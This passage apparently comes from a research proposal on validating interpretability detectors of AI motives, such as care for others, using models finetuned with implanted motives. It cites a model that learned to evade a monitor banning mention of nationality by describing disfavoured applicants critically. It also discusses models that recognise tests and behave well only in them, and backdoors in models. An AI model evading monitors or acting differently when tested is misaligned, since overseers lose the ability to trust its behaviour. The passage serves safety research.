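Smith and colleagues object that this kind of training shapes what a model does but doesn't establish why. In one of their examples, which also involves loans, researchers rewarded a model for summarizing applications in a way that led to decisions favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language. The training data fit two explanations. The model may have been planning to get past the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of writing critically about some people without representing any reason for it.

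The loan decisions in the six-group design would have the same problem. A model trained to warn borrowers about large penalties might care how they fare, or it might have learned to give warnings when penalties are large. Researchers should therefore label each model based on choice tests after training, in situations unlike the training data. A model trained on loans could be tested with a tenant about to sign a bad lease, or a patient who has misread a dose, where helping requires the model to give something up. If it protects the borrower and ignores the patient, "cares about others" is the wrong label, and the researchers should change it or leave the model out.

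Smith and colleagues are right that the same tests would apply to an ordinary model. The tests are still necessary after training, but training makes them easier to interpret because the researchers know what they rewarded and can reward something slightly different in the next model to see what changes. They also know which cue signaled being watched, because they chose it. With an ordinary assistant, they would have to guess which features of a conversation it associates with grading.

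Even if choice tests can establish some models' motives, a detector would be useful for models that recognize the tests and behave well in them. Researchers can use the labelled models to check whether the detector agrees with the tests where the tests can be trusted. Neither the tests nor the detector could establish a difference in motive between two models that made the same choices in every situation anyone could set up, since nobody would know how to label them.

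### Whether implanted motives are too easy to find

A motive that researchers implant through brief, narrow finetuning may leave a much clearer mark than one that develops over months of training. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that such finetuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations. An AI agent could infer the subject of the training data much better by comparing activations before and after training than by questioning the model. Anthropic's backdoor, which random directions could sometimes detect, seems to have left this kind of clear mark.

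A motive that researchers implant with a few thousand conversations could have a stronger or weaker representation than one that shapes a model's behaviour throughout training. Nobody knows which is more common, so a detector that passes on implanted motives might still fail on natural ones. Failure on implanted motives would be more informative, because if a care direction can't distinguish models trained to differ in concern, there is little reason to trust its reading of an ordinary assistant.

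Researchers can also make the test harder in stages. The auditing agent's success rate, averaged across tools, ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest, although all the types had the same 14 behaviours. Mixing the loan decisions with a lot of ordinary conversation should make the motive less obvious. A detector that was almost as accurate on the hardest models as on the easiest would be a better candidate for detecting natural motives than one that worked only on the easiest.

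Finally, a detector might respond to whether a model has had extra training. Anthropic's comparison with Claude 2 doesn't rule this out, because that model had neither the backdoor nor the training that inserted it. Extra training can also change measures of care. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments, ordinary instruction training with no material about animals raised a base model's ANIMA score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%, presumably because the model became better at answering questions.

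The research on warm models had a similar gap. Ibrahim and colleagues attributed the loss of reliability to warmth. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, found that training in a neutral tone also made models less reliable. They attribute the loss to a mismatch between the training material and the tests. The group trained on recipes is meant to catch this kind of error. If this group scores as high as the models with concern, the detector measures how much a model has changed. If its scores stay close to the original model's, and the groups without concern score low after just as much training, extra training can't explain the high scores of the models with concern.
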